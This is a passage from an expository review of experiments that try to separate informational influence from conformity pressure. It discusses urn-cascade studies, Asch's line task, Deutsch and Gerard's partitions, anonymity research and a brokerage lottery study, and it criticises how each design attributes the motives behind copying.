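The same people made the opposite mistake with weak signals. When a single public guess contradicted a signal that was right 12 times in 21, the average participant followed the guess only slightly more often than her own signal, although the incentive to follow the guess was 1.75 times as strong. People may therefore respond too little to the quality of their own evidence. That would lead them to follow others too rarely when their evidence is weak and too often when it is strong, even without a social motive.

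### Predecessors who know nothing

An experimenter can also remove the information from other people's choices. In Goeree and Yariv's (2015) *Conformity in the Lab*, the first three people in each sequence guessed which jar was in use without drawing a ball. From the fourth person on, each participant chose between drawing a ball and seeing the earlier guesses of people who had not drawn one. Those guesses contained no evidence about the jar, because the first three people had none and anyone who later chose to see the guesses gained none. Participants were told that nobody would reveal which option a person had chosen.

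A person who only wants to be right should always draw the ball. But participants asked for the uninformative guesses 34% of the time, and 88% of those who did then followed them. Someone choosing between the two jars at random would match the earlier guesses about half the time, so 88% is clear evidence of imitation. This imitation cannot be informational influence based on real evidence, though a participant may have believed the guesses were informative.

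Goeree and Yariv considered several other explanations. One was that some people dislike earning more or less than others, and making the same guess as everyone else would avoid that. In a second treatment, the researchers paid everyone according to the jar that the majority chose, which made all earnings equal. Participants in this treatment chose to see the earlier guesses 51% of the time, and 59% of those who saw them followed the majority.

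Goeree and Yariv call this a stronger version of the first result, but it is stronger only in what participants chose to see. The 59% rate is not far above chance. In each treatment, participants both asked for the uninformative guesses and followed them in about 30% of choices, calculated by multiplying the two percentages.

The results for higher stakes are harder to reconcile with a fixed taste for agreement. When Goeree and Yariv multiplied the stakes by five, participants still asked for the uninformative guesses nearly 50% of the time under both payment schemes. Under the choice rule, raising the reward R while leaving the weight w unchanged should make people less willing to give up a useful ball. Under individual pay, the rate instead rose from 34% to nearly 50%. This fits better with some participants believing that the earlier guesses were informative.

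To check for this possibility, Goeree and Yariv asked participants at the end of each session to explain their behaviour in their own words, and a research assistant classified the low-stakes explanations by how confused they were. This is a sensible way to find people who misunderstood the rules, but it is less likely to catch someone who understood them and still felt that several matching guesses must mean something.

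Goeree and Yariv tested for an intrinsic wish to follow others, which can operate when nobody is watching. Conformity pressure requires an audience, and their main measure was what participants chose to look at in private. Even if all the copying reflected a taste for agreement, it would therefore not necessarily be conformity pressure.

### Separate weights for one's own evidence and other people's

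Researchers can measure how far people lean towards others by estimating a separate weight for each source of evidence. This is easiest with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because Bayes' rule then becomes addition. With the basic urns, an *a* adds 0.69 to the log-odds on A and a *b* subtracts 0.69. If the urns are equally likely at the outset, the regression is

log-odds of A = (own weight × own evidence) + (others' weight × others' evidence)

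If participants report probabilities, the researcher converts each report into log-odds and finds the weights on the participant's own signal and on the others' evidence that best fit the reports. Someone who follows Bayes' rule gives each a weight of 1. After two informative guesses of A and her own *b*, her log-odds of A are −0.69 + 1.39 = 0.69, which is a probability of 0.67. A participant who gives the others' evidence a weight of 1.5 reports 0.80 instead, and one who gives it a weight of 0.5 is undecided because it exactly offsets her own *b*.

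When participants only make guesses, the researcher uses a logistic regression to estimate the weight of each kind of evidence, meaning how much it changes the log-odds of guessing A. Someone who makes fewer random mistakes will have larger weights on both kinds, so the ratio between the weights is more useful than either weight alone.

The researcher has to vary the participant's own evidence and the evidence from earlier guesses separately, for instance by changing the precision of the participant's signal while keeping the earlier guesses the same. She also has to work out how much evidence those guesses contain. If she counts every guess in a long cascade as an independent draw from the urn, she will greatly overestimate that evidence, and participants who correctly ignore guesses that only copy earlier ones will appear to underweight it.

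Participants make this mistake too. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, asked people to take turns entering the sum of their own signal and all earlier participants' signals. The right method is to add one's own signal to the last entry. If the first three signals are 3, 2 and 1, the correct entries are 3, 5 and 6, and the fourth person should add her signal to 6. If she adds it to the sum of the three entries, 14, she counts the first signal three times. About 75% of participants used the right method. The other 25% neglected the repetition and so copied too much.

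March and Ziegelmeyer also estimated weights for individual participants. Almost a sixth treated the signals they inferred from others' guesses as at least 50% more informative than Bayes' rule would. But a weight that is too high can have several causes. Suppose that two people have guessed A on the basis of two *a* draws from the basic urns, and that the next participant's own signal favours B with odds of 6:1. The evidence gives A a probability of 0.40, and a correct guess is worth 9 points. Three different people might still guess A:

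- Ines gives the others' evidence a weight of 1.5, which raises her probability for A to 0.57.
- Tomas applies Bayes' rule correctly but thinks the others' signals were right 74% of the time, when the true figure was 67%. He also arrives at 0.57.
- Lena correctly puts A at 0.40, but agreeing with the others in public is worth 2 points to her. Guessing A is worth 3.6 + 2 = 5.6 points and guessing B is worth 5.4.

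In a regression on their guesses, all three could appear to put too much weight on others' evidence. If the experimenter convinced them of the true precision of the earlier signals, only Tomas would switch to B. If she kept their guesses secret, only Lena would switch.

March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to look for the source of the excess, while keeping the unobserved participants' guesses private. In one, participants saw other people's signals directly, so they didn't have to infer anything from guesses. The average participant with a strong signal still went against it when the incentive to keep to it was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to abandon it. In another, the guesses came from computers that followed Bayes' rule, and participants followed them even more. In the third, the guesses came from other people.

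March and Ziegelmeyer labelled participants who tended to follow too much "conformists". Conformists made up 14% of participants when the signals were visible, 44% when the guesses came from computers and 34% when they came from people. A wish to please others can't explain why the figure was highest with computers. The researchers attribute the excessive following to errors in applying Bayes' rule and in working out what a guess reveals. Uncertainty about how other people made their guesses partly offset this excess.

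Their first experiment also allows a rough test of whether being seen creates pressure to agree. Some participants guessed in public and others in private, but both groups learned from the public guesses, and the public group had the same medium signals as some of the private group. Pressure to agree should have made the public group follow others more. Its members were instead clearly reluctant to go against their own signals when the expected cost of this caution was low to moderate, while the private group followed others fairly successfully. The procedures also differed, since the private group answered for many possible runs of guesses with the same signal, but the difference in behavior is still the opposite of what conformity pressure would produce.

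## Public and private answers in Asch-type experiments

Urn experiments give people a hard question and little reason to mind disagreeing. By contrast, in experiments first reported in 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked a question that people almost never got wrong alone, and made disagreeing uncomfortable by having a roomful of others answer wrongly before the participant spoke. The usual interpretation is that someone who can see the right answer doesn't need other people's evidence, so any copying must come from conformity pressure. Later experimenters tested this interpretation by comparing the answers people gave in front of a group with those they gave privately.

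### The line task

Asch gave his fullest account of the experiment in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). A male student joined seven to nine peers in a classroom, all of whom were following a script. The experimenter showed them a card with one line and a card with three, and asked each student in turn which of the three matched the first. The two wrong lines differed from the first by between 3/4 of an inch and 1 3/4 inches. On 12 of the 18 trials, the peers all gave the same wrong answer. The participant sat next to last, so he heard all but one of them before he answered. Asch told the peers not to look directly at him or feign surprise at his answers, so the pressure was fairly mild.

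The 123 students who faced a wrong majority made errors on 36.8% of these trials. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, made errors on 0.7%. Of the 123, 29 never erred and six erred on all twelve trials. On the trials where the peers answered correctly, the participants made only three errors in 738 answers.

The peers clearly caused the errors, but an easy question does not rule out informational influence. If people judging alone are right 99 times in 100, their answers are excellent evidence. Suppose the participant considers everyone's eyesight, including his own, equally reliable and assumes that the others judged independently. One peer's contrary answer then cancels out what he sees, and a second makes the peers' answer about 99% likely to be correct. He faces seven or more such peers. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) made the same point in *A Study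 of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They wrote that with his eyes shut, the participant might safely bet his life on what the others said, but that his difficulty is that he can also see for himself.

A participant can reject this conclusion if he doubts that the others judged independently. If they all repeated the first speaker, their answers amount to one person's judgment, which is no more reliable than his own. Some of Asch's participants suspected this, and several of them still gave the majority's answer.

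In a variation with 18 participants, Asch changed how much the lines differed in length. The error rate fell from 57% to 26% as the difference grew from a quarter of an inch to three quarters. Informational herding and conformity pressure would both produce this drop, because a person who is surer of the answer needs other people's evidence less and also gives up more by saying something else.

### What participants said afterwards

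Asch interviewed each participant right after the session. Some of those who had gone along with the group had decided their own eyes were at fault and gave the group's answer because they thought it was correct, which is informational influence. Others never believed the group but could not bear to look peculiar, which is public compliance. A very few insisted they had always reported what they saw.

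One student who went along with the majority eight times described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." Seven other people disagreed with him, and he knew they were all normal. But he also disliked being the only one to disagree, and he worried about spoiling the experimenter's statistics. Many participants gave mixed reasons like these, so the interviews don't provide a percentage for each motive.

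The answers to Asch's standard questions show that doubt was common. He asked 54 participants whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, and 70% said yes. Of 47 participants, 40% said they had doubted their own vision. These figures include people who never gave in. Participants who had gone along may also have exaggerated their doubts, because an honest mistake is easier to admit than a fear of disagreeing. Their accounts were unreliable in other ways too. For example, one man who made eight errors thought he had knowingly given a wrong answer three or four times.

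Asch could also roughly compare friends with strangers. At one of his three colleges, the scripted peers were often the participant's acquaintances and sometimes his friends, whom he would have to face again. Pressure should have been highest there, and Asch thought these students were in the strongest conflict, but they erred on 33% of trials, compared with 43% and 39% at the other two colleges. The differences were not statistically significant. These students' college also taught them to stand up for their convictions, which may have offset the extra pressure.

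### Written answers

To test the effect of speaking in public, Asch arranged for 14 participants to arrive "late". The experimenter told them it was too late to join the spoken round but invited them to sit with the group and write down their answers. They still heard the wrong answers before giving their own, so almost the only change was that the group no longer heard theirs.

The error rate fell from 36.8% when participants answered aloud to 12.5% when they wrote their answers. The written errors were also smaller. On trials where the peers chose the line that was furthest off, all ten written errors were for the other wrong line, which was closer to the correct length. Among participants who answered aloud, 81% of the errors on such trials matched the peers' choice.

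Subtraction can separate pressure from informational influence in these figures. The drop in errors from spoken to written answers, 24.3 percentage points, measures pressure. The remaining gap between written answers and the answers people give alone, 11.8 points, measures informational influence. On this reading, about two thirds of the effect was pressure.

The written answers were not fully private, as Asch acknowledged. All but one of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so some of the 11.8 points may reflect pressure from the experimenter. Arriving late may instead have lowered the figure. A man who missed the start and took no part in the spoken round might feel less like a member of the group, and so care less about agreeing with it, regardless of who would see his answer.

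### Deutsch and Gerard's conditions

Deutsch and Gerard made the same comparison within one experiment, with 101 students at New York University. They kept Asch's line task but used three scripted peers whom the participant did not know. Each participant went through the 18 trials twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, with the lines removed about three seconds before the first answer. The majority was wrong on 24 of these 36 trials. They also varied three other factors.

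The first was whether participants could see one another. In the face-to-face version, everyone spoke aloud. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions and pressed buttons. Each believed that he was Subject No. 3, that the lights on his panel showed the answers of Nos. 1, 2 and 4, and that his own answer lit up on their panels. In fact, an assistant controlled the lights.

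Some of the people behind partitions were also competing as a team. The researchers told them that their group was one of twenty, and that each member of the five groups with the fewest errors would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play. An error by any member counted against the group.

Finally, some participants committed themselves to an answer by writing it down before seeing anyone else's. They wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, a signed sheet that they knew would go to the experimenter, or a "Magic Pad" that they wiped clean after each trial. The table shows the average number of errors that followed the peers' answers.

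| Setting | Answer written first | Lines in view (of 12) | From memory (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | None | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Partitions | None | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Partitions, team prize | None | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Partitions | Erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Face to face | Unsigned sheet | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Partitions | Unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
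| Face to face | Signed sheet | 1.13 | 1.39 | 2.52 |
| Partitions | Signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

When participants had not committed to an answer beforehand, partitions reduced the average number of errors by 1.16, to 5.92. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this reduction to normative influence. They did not test anyone alone, but noted that Asch's control group had averaged well under one error, so the peers' answers must have caused most of the errors that remained behind partitions. They concluded that people had taken those answers as evidence, and thought that informational influence could explain most of the results of earlier experiments on group pressure, including Asch's.

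By this subtraction, pressure accounts for less than a fifth of the effect, compared with about two thirds in Asch's figures. The main reason may be that Asch's writers kept their answers from the peers altogether, while Deutsch and Gerard's participants believed that the peers still saw an answer from "No. 3" but could not see who gave it. Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face participants also answered in front of three strangers, which probably put less pressure on them to begin with.

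### Problems with the subtraction

The partitions did not make everyone feel anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard had assumed that participants would realise nobody could tell which of them had pressed a button, but questionnaires afterwards showed that many did not realise this. For these participants, the partitions hid facial reactions but did little else to reduce pressure, so some of the 5.92 errors may have come from pressure. If so, the subtraction understates pressure and overstates informational influence.

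Partitions can also change the evidence participants get from their peers' answers. Participants in the same room can hear how quickly and confidently their peers answer, which they can't tell from a light on a panel. One of Asch's participants said he would probably have changed his answers if the others had sounded doubtful. If voices are more convincing than lights, part of the 1.16 is a loss of informational influence that is counted as pressure when one condition is subtracted from the other.

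The difference of 1.16 errors is also small compared with how much people differ. Deutsch and Gerard report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, which is hard to believe given how much scores varied in Asch's main experiment, where the standard deviation was about 3.8 errors on 12 trials. If Deutsch and Gerard's participants varied as much, two groups of 13 would differ by at least 1.16 errors over 24 trials more than half the time, even if partitions had no effect. The paper doesn't give the spread of its own scores, which may have been smaller. But the experiment is much better evidence that people copy behind partitions than of how much the partitions reduced copying.

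Another problem is that the baseline comes from people who could see the lines. People working alone from memory might make more errors, and subtracting the baseline would wrongly attribute the extra errors to the peers. With the lines in view, where Asch's baseline does apply, the partitions reduced errors only slightly, from 3.00 to 2.77. Four fifths of the total drop came from the memory trials.

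This pattern points to a deeper objection, which is that the two influences may not add up. In the choice rule given earlier, a person goes along when her probability for the group's answer is above a bar, and an audience lowers the bar. Suppose that the bar is 0.5 in private and 0.4 in public, and that ten people do the task:

- With the lines in view, eight of them give the group's answer a probability of 0.05 and two give it 0.6. Two people go along in public and the same two in private, so the subtraction puts pressure at zero.
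- From memory, four give it 0.05, three give it 0.45 and three give it 0.6. Six go along in public and three in private, so the subtraction attributes half the copying to pressure.

Subtracting the rate of conformity in private from the rate in public counts only the people whose answers change because the group can hear them. There are more of these people when the question is harder, even if the wish to agree is equally strong. The subtraction also misses the pressure on anyone who already believes the group, since they would give the same answer in private. Even with perfect anonymity, a small difference between public and private answers would not establish that people felt little pressure.

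Deutsch and Gerard hypothesized that people who are unsure of their own judgment are more open to both normative and informational influence, and participants did make more errors when they judged the lines from memory. Those who started with the memory trials also made more errors over the whole session, averaging 5.71, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. People who had gone along with the group once seemed readier to do so again, so a participant's later answers may partly reflect a wish to be consistent with earlier ones.

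### The team prize

The team prize had the largest effect in the experiment. It more than doubled errors behind partitions, from 5.92 to 12.47, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. Deutsch and Gerard explained the effect as normative influence. Seven of the 15 participants in this condition spontaneously mentioned a sense of obligation to the group, compared with none in the matching condition without a prize.

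The result is still strange, because every wrong answer hurt the team. Someone who trusted her own eyes and wanted the team to win should have given the answer she saw. In Hung and Plott's urn experiment, by contrast, paying participants when the majority was correct made them copy others less. The results may differ because an urn player knows that her draw gives her information the others lack, while someone looking at the same lines as everyone else may not think she has anything to add.

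The prize may also have strengthened informational influence, since people with theatre tickets at stake might well look harder, and a participant could reasonably trust their answers more. Deutsch and Gerard argued that strangers should trust each other's answers equally with or without a prize, because everyone was trying to be accurate in both cases. An experimenter could separate informational influence from the effect of being on a team by offering the peers a prize for accuracy that the participant has no share in, which would make their answers more believable without creating a team.

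If obligation was the cause, it influenced people's answers even though no one could identify who had dissented. Hiding people's names therefore does not reliably remove social motives, and anonymity among peers who share a group identity may even increase conformity.

### Writing an answer first

Committing to an answer reduced errors more than partitions did. When participants sat face to face, having them write their answers on a sheet and sign it cut average errors from 7.08 to 2.52. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to an opposing normative influence. They argued that people felt they should stand by what they had written, which offset their wish to agree with the group.

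The unsigned sheet was supposed to be private, but it reduced errors as much as the signed one did. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that participants thought someone might see it. The erasable pad was a better test of private commitment, because nobody else could learn what had been written on it. When participants sat behind partitions, the pad reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90, while the unsigned sheet reduced them to 1.37. People seem to care about consistency even when only they know about it, and to care more when others might find out.

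The effect of the pad has simpler explanations than a motive to be consistent. A participant who has to write down an answer must first look properly at the lines. She also can't later misremember what she thought before the others spoke, a benefit that Deutsch and Gerard mention. Both would reduce her reliance on her peers.

The commitment results also make it harder to treat the errors participants made behind partitions as sincere belief. If participants had concluded that their peers were right, having written down their first guess should not have stopped most of them from saying so. Either many of them held that belief very weakly, or they had not formed a judgment before hearing the others.

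Asking for a private answer first can change the public answer that follows. Errors fell by a third even with the erasable pad. A study that measures each person's view before and after the group speaks therefore needs a comparison group that answers only afterwards. Studies that privately probe AI agents need the same precaution.

### Varying both motives at once

In 1983, the psychologist Chester Insko and colleagues tried to vary both motives separately. Participants judged which of two colours a third colour resembled more, after hearing scripted peers answer. Some answered in public and others in private. The experimenter also told some that an instrument could determine the correct answer and others that nothing could. People conformed more in public than in private, and more when they thought the correct answer could be determined. The second effect also appeared among those who answered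 in private.

This design improves on the subtraction because it manipulates informational influence separately, through the promise of a correct answer, rather than treating it as whatever remains after pressure has gone. The promise gives people a stronger reason to be right, but in public it may also mean that the experimenter could expose them as wrong in front of others. The results from private answers are therefore the better evidence of informational influence.

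Insko and colleagues added majority size to the design in 1985. Bond (2005), in *Group Size and Conformity*, also examined majority size, combining the results of 125 Asch-type experiments in a meta-analysis. He argued that normative influence is likely to be stronger when people answer publicly and face to face, and informational influence when they answer privately and learn the majority's views indirectly. The effect of majority size should then depend on which influence is stronger, and Bond found that it did differ between public and private answers.

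The finding is indirect evidence that the two settings involve different processes, because studies that use private answers may also differ from those that use public answers in their tasks, participants and ways of presenting the majority. Randomly assigning participants to answer publicly or privately within one experiment avoids this problem, which is why small experiments like Asch's and Deutsch and Gerard's are still useful.

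An earlier meta-analysis by Bond and Smith (1996) is less informative about motives. Adetula and colleagues say it covered 133 studies and found that conformity was higher in collectivist cultures and had declined over time. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that the average error rate was 25% among 44 close replications of Asch's experiment. These figures show that the effect is real and that Asch's 36.8% is on the high side. But a culture could have a higher rate either because its members dislike public disagreement more or because they trust one another's judgment more.

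### Paying for correct answers

Experimenters can also separate the motives by varying how much they pay for correct answers. Under the choice rule, higher pay should reduce public compliance, but it should not reduce copying by people who think the group is right.

Franzen and Mader tested whether paying for correct answers reduces conformity, using 202 participants at the University of Bern and five scripted peers per session. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and a randomly chosen half earned another franc for each correct answer. On the six trials with a wrong majority, participants without the bonus averaged 1.97 errors (33%), and those with it averaged 1.47 (25%).

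Paying participants a franc for each correct answer removed about a quarter of the errors. Some of these errors were probably compliance, though paid participants may also have looked more carefully at the lines. Franzen and Mader conclude that money doesn't eliminate the effect of group pressure. That goes a little further than their evidence, because they kept all answers public and did not test anyone alone. The remaining 25% error rate could reflect pressure too strong for a franc to overcome, or participants who believed the group.

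Studies with harder questions found the opposite effect. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues (1996), reviewed by Franzen and Mader, 90 people tried to identify or describe men they had seen, after two scripted peers gave wrong answers. The prospect of a $20 prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In online experiments by Bhanot and Williamson (2020), participants saw the most popular answer to each of 60 trivia questions, and paying them for correct answers made them choose it more often. Paying for accuracy seems to reduce copying when people can see the right answer and increase it when they can't. This is what one would expect if pressure matters more on easy questions and evidence matters more on hard ones, though Franzen and Mader regard this literature as inconclusive and some of the experiments were small.

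Franzen and Mader also asked participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. The share who said yes was on average 38 percentage points higher when the peers had said yes than when they had said no. These questions have no correct answer to pay for, so the payment test doesn't apply. An older result suggests that peers may influence political answers even without an audience. In a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield, in which answers were anonymous, 58% of people who saw others endorse a statement in favour of suspending free speech agreed with it, compared with 19% of those who answered alone. The two experiments used different questions in different countries, so the similar size of the effects may be a coincidence.

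### Asking again after the group has gone

The group's presence may still influence an answer given privately during the experiment. Experimenters can ask participants again after the group has left, to see whether they still give the group's answer.

Asch did something close to this. During the interview, he showed participants some of the lines that they had misjudged 15 to 20 minutes earlier. This time they judged all of these lines correctly, and some were astonished at their earlier answers. But Asch had already told them that the majority had been acting, so even a person who had sincerely trusted the group would have trusted her own eyes again. The retest shows that the group had not permanently changed how the lines looked to anyone, but it can't distinguish people who had believed the group from people who had only pretended to.

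Micah Edelson and colleagues (2011) used a task more likely to produce lasting change. Small groups watched a documentary together, and each person later answered questions about it alone. Days later, the participants answered again while seeing what they took to be the other viewers' answers, some of which were false. They adopted the false answer about two thirds of the time, even though they had previously been right and confident. When the researchers told them that the answers they had seen were random and tested them again, about four in ten of the errors persisted.

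The persistent errors are good evidence of private acceptance, because participants no longer had any reason to agree with the others. The errors that disappeared are ambiguous for the same reason as Asch's. Telling people that the answers were random removes the evidence along with the pressure, so people would have reason to change back whether they had believed the answers or only complied. Persistence also depends on memory, since people may forget an answer they accepted for good reasons, or later remember an answer they gave to fit in as their own.

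In a better retest, the experimenter would question participants again in private before revealing anything about the scripted peers, so that the peers stayed credible. She would make clear that neither the group nor anyone connected with it would see the answers. Some participants would answer only in private, so that she could tell whether a persistent error came from belief or from a wish to stand by an earlier statement. Franzen and Mader used part of this design. After the political questions, each participant went to a separate room to fill in a personality questionnaire on a laptop. Repeating the five political questions there would have shown how many of the opinions participants maintained in private.

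## Anonymity and other changes of audience

Experimenters who want to remove conformity pressure often make participants anonymous. But researchers use "anonymous" for several arrangements, most of which change both who sees participants' answers and what evidence participants get from their peers.

### Four kinds of anonymity

Suppose the fourth member of the hiring committee is about to vote after hearing the other members vote for A. The chair could make the vote anonymous in four ways:

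- Hidden answer: she votes on a slip that the other members never see.
- Unnamed answer: everyone learns what the votes were, but not who cast them.
- Unknown peers: she hears the votes but never learns who the other members are.
- No future meeting: the members vote face to face but expect never to see each other again.

Hiding a voter's own answer is the only change of audience that leaves her information the same, provided that the chair does not hide anyone else's vote. She still hears the same votes from the same people, and only what they learn about her changes.

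Making a committee's votes anonymous usually removes everyone's name at once. A member can then no longer tell which vote came from the colleague who knows the field best, or learn over several rounds whose votes tend to be right. The chair could avoid this by removing only that member's name, but the others would still see the vote and might guess whose it was. Deutsch and Gerard's partitions had this weakness.

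Participants may find strangers more or less credible than people they know. Suppose a participant's own file favours B and has a two-in-three chance of being right. Two colleagues, each relying on a separate file, have voted for A. If she knows that these colleagues are also right two times in three, A has a 67% probability of being correct and she should vote for A. If two strangers cast the same votes and she thinks strangers are right only 55% of the time, the probability falls to 43% and she should vote for B. An experimenter who replaced the colleagues with strangers to reduce pressure would see copying fall and might attribute this to the lower pressure, even if the participant's wish to agree had not changed. Urn experiments largely avoid this problem by telling participants how reliable everyone's signals are.

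A participant has less to fear from people she doesn't expect to meet again. But a similar side effect is that these people may take less care over their votes if they will never have to defend them, which gives her a reason to trust those votes less.

### When anonymity increases conformity

Anonymity may also fail to reduce social influence. The SIDE model, which Reicher, Spears and Postmes developed in *A Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Phenomena* (1995), predicts that anonymity can make people conform more to their group's norms.

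Experiments did not consistently support the opposite view, held by earlier psychologists, that people who feel submerged in a crowd lose their sense of themselves as individuals and stop following social norms. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) describes an experiment in which women wearing oversized hoods and coats gave longer electric shocks than women wearing name tags. But soldiers in another experiment gave longer shocks when they were identifiable, and in a third, people dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than people in Ku Klux Klan robes. Participants' behavior seemed to depend on what kind of group they appeared to belong to.

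The SIDE model explains this by how people think of themselves. Faces and personal details draw attention to differences between group members. When these cues are hidden, a member who already feels she belongs to the group thinks of herself less as an individual and more as a member, and so adopts the group's norm as her own, which is a form of private acceptance. Under the model, being identifiable can also make people comply, but mainly with the norms of powerful outsiders who could punish them.

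*Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Postmes, Spears and colleagues, 2001) tested the model with 75 students in 21 groups. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and unscrambled sentences. Most of the sentences contained words about efficiency for some students and words about helping people for others. A game then encouraged the students to identify with their group. Finally, each group discussed by computer how an overstretched hospital should treat its patients. Some groups could see photographs of their members on the screen and others could not.

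Only groups without photographs preferred solutions that matched the words they had unscrambled. In a second experiment, some members of each group had not unscrambled such words. They followed the lead of those who had, but only when the group was anonymous.

This is evidence that hiding people's faces can increase conformity. The study did not test the effect of hiding their answers, because everyone in the group saw every message, labelled with a user name such as A1. The photographs may also have changed how credible the members seemed to each other.

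Huang and Li combined the results of 13 journal articles on anonymity and conformity online. On average, anonymity increased conformity, but the effect size was only 0.16. The effect was larger for visual anonymity (0.33), and they found no clear effect of putting people in separate rooms or withholding personal information. The effect of anonymity was also larger when participants knew there was a rival group (0.22) than when there was none (0.10). Huang and Li included only published articles, so the average may be too high if journals rejected studies that found no effect.

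In a 2005 experiment, anonymity reduced conformity when group members had built a shared identity by interacting, but increased it when their identity came from a category they belonged to. Anonymity therefore has no single effect that an experimenter could correct for.

The choice rule given earlier leaves out this kind of influence, because its only social term disappears when nobody can see the answer. Suppose that feeling like a group member adds a separate value to giving the group's answer, whether or not anyone is watching. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem. A correct answer is worth 9 points, and a participant thinks the group's answer, A, has a 1/3 chance of being right. On accuracy alone, A is worth 3 points to her and the other answer, B, is worth 6, so she needs more than 3 extra points to choose A.

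| Condition | Value of approval | Value of acting as a member | Total value of A | Value of B | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | A |
| Unnamed | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | A |
| Hidden | 0 | 4 | 7 | 6 | A |

Removing her name reduces the value of approval from 4 points to 1, but her answer doesn't change. An experimenter who compared the named and unnamed conditions would conclude that there had been no pressure. One who compared the named and hidden conditions would conclude that she believed the group, although she thinks it is probably wrong.

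People who copy as much when anonymous as when named may still have been under pressure when named, and copying anonymously does not necessarily mean treating the others' choices as evidence. To test whether it does, an experimenter can keep the answers hidden and make the peers' evidence weaker. This should reduce informational influence, but a wish to act as a group member should persist. The experimenter could also attribute the same answers to members of another group and tell participants that both groups are equally reliable.

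### Learning what a friend wanted

Another approach is to leave the audience alone and vary one reason for copying at a time. Bursztyn, Ederer and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding Mechanisms Underlying Peer Effects*, did this with 150 pairs of friends or relatives who were clients of a brokerage in Brazil. When someone buys an investment, his friend may want it because his choice suggests that it is good. She may also want it because he owns it, for example so that she doesn't fall behind him financially. Normally anyone who chooses to buy an investment also comes to own it, so the researchers used a lottery to separate the two:

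1. A broker phoned one member of the pair and offered him a new investment. The minimum was R$2,000, over $1,000 at the time and about half the median client's monthly income.
2. If he wanted it, a computer drew a random number that gave him a 50% chance of being allowed to buy it.
3. On the same day, the same broker phoned the other member of the pair and described the same investment and lottery.
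4. Before asking for her decision, the broker either did not mention her friend or told her that he had wanted to buy and whether the lottery had let him.

In 78 pairs, the first member wanted to buy. The table shows what the second member did.

| What she heard about her friend | Clients | Wanted to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 42% |
| He wanted the investment but lost the lottery | 24 | 71% |
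| He wanted the investment and got it | 28 | 93% |

Hearing that a friend had wanted the investment raised the purchase rate by 29 percentage points, and hearing that the friend also owned it raised the rate by another 22. Both differences were barely statistically significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.044), and the groups were small. If two more of the clients whose friends had lost the lottery had wanted to buy, the effect of ownership would have fallen to 14 points.

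The 29-point effect looks like informational influence. Learning of a friend's choice raised purchases by 58 points among clients who rated their own financial knowledge as low but had about zero effect among those who rated it higher, as one would expect if people with weaker private signals rely more on others. Bursztyn and colleagues also estimated a larger effect for friends with more financial knowledge, at 38 points compared with 13. This difference fits the theory but could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.42).

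Bursztyn and colleagues call the 22-point effect "social utility". It covers any way in which a friend's ownership makes the investment more attractive, so it is not a measure of conformity pressure. In a later survey of clients who had wanted to buy the investment after hearing that their friend owned it, 60% said that earning the same return as the friend had been a significant factor, and 44% cited being able to discuss the investment with him. Both are reasons to match a friend's choice even if he would not mind a different one.

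Ownership may also have made the friend's choice more convincing. In the survey, 74% of clients who knew that their friend owned the investment said his choice had raised their opinion of it, compared with 57% of those whose friend had lost the lottery. This difference could also be due to chance, and it almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the clients' characteristics. But the survey took place months later and asked directly about the motives the researchers had in mind.

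The lottery also gave the second client some protection from being judged. If she did not end up with the investment, her friend could not tell whether she had turned it down or lost the lottery. If 71% of clients want an investment and half of those lose the lottery, 55% of the clients who end up without it had wanted it. Only 11% of clients who heard about their friend's choice said they had worried that other clients would learn of their own decision. An experimenter could study conformity pressure in a similar way by varying how often a random process overrides a participant's public answer. The more often answers are overridden, the less her peers can infer from one that disagrees with theirs.

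### A computer in place of a person

Replacing human peers with computers might reduce participants' need to please them, but participants may also think a computer is more or less accurate than a person. In the urn experiments by March and Ziegelmeyer, excessive following was more common when the guesses came from computers than from people. A simple comparison between human and computer partners would therefore mix differences in credibility with differences in the wish to please.

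Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, dealt with this by also varying whether the partner moved a long way towards the participant's answers or hardly moved. If people feel they should return the favour, they should follow a flexible partner more than a stubborn one, but only if they think the partner is human, since few people would feel they owe a computer anything.

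The 60 participants arrived in groups of three and met briefly before the experiment. On each trial, a participant saw a series of dots, marked where the first one had appeared and rated her confidence from 1 to 6. She then saw her partner's estimate. On half the trials she watched the partner revise his estimate, and on the other half she revised hers, knowing that he would see the revision. She had four partners in turn. The researchers told her that two were other participants and two were computers, but a program generated all four partners' estimates. One "human" and one "computer" were flexible, and the others were stubborn.

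The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards her partner's estimate, as a share of the distance between their two estimates. If the estimates were 40 degrees apart and she moved 10 degrees, her score was 0.25. On average, participants moved about a third of the way.

Participants moved further when they were less confident, whether they thought the partner was a person or a computer, as informational influence predicts. How far the partner had just moved towards them mattered only when they thought he was human. The estimated effect of his last move was 0.17 for human partners (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.28) and 0.01 for computers (−0.10 to 0.14), and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

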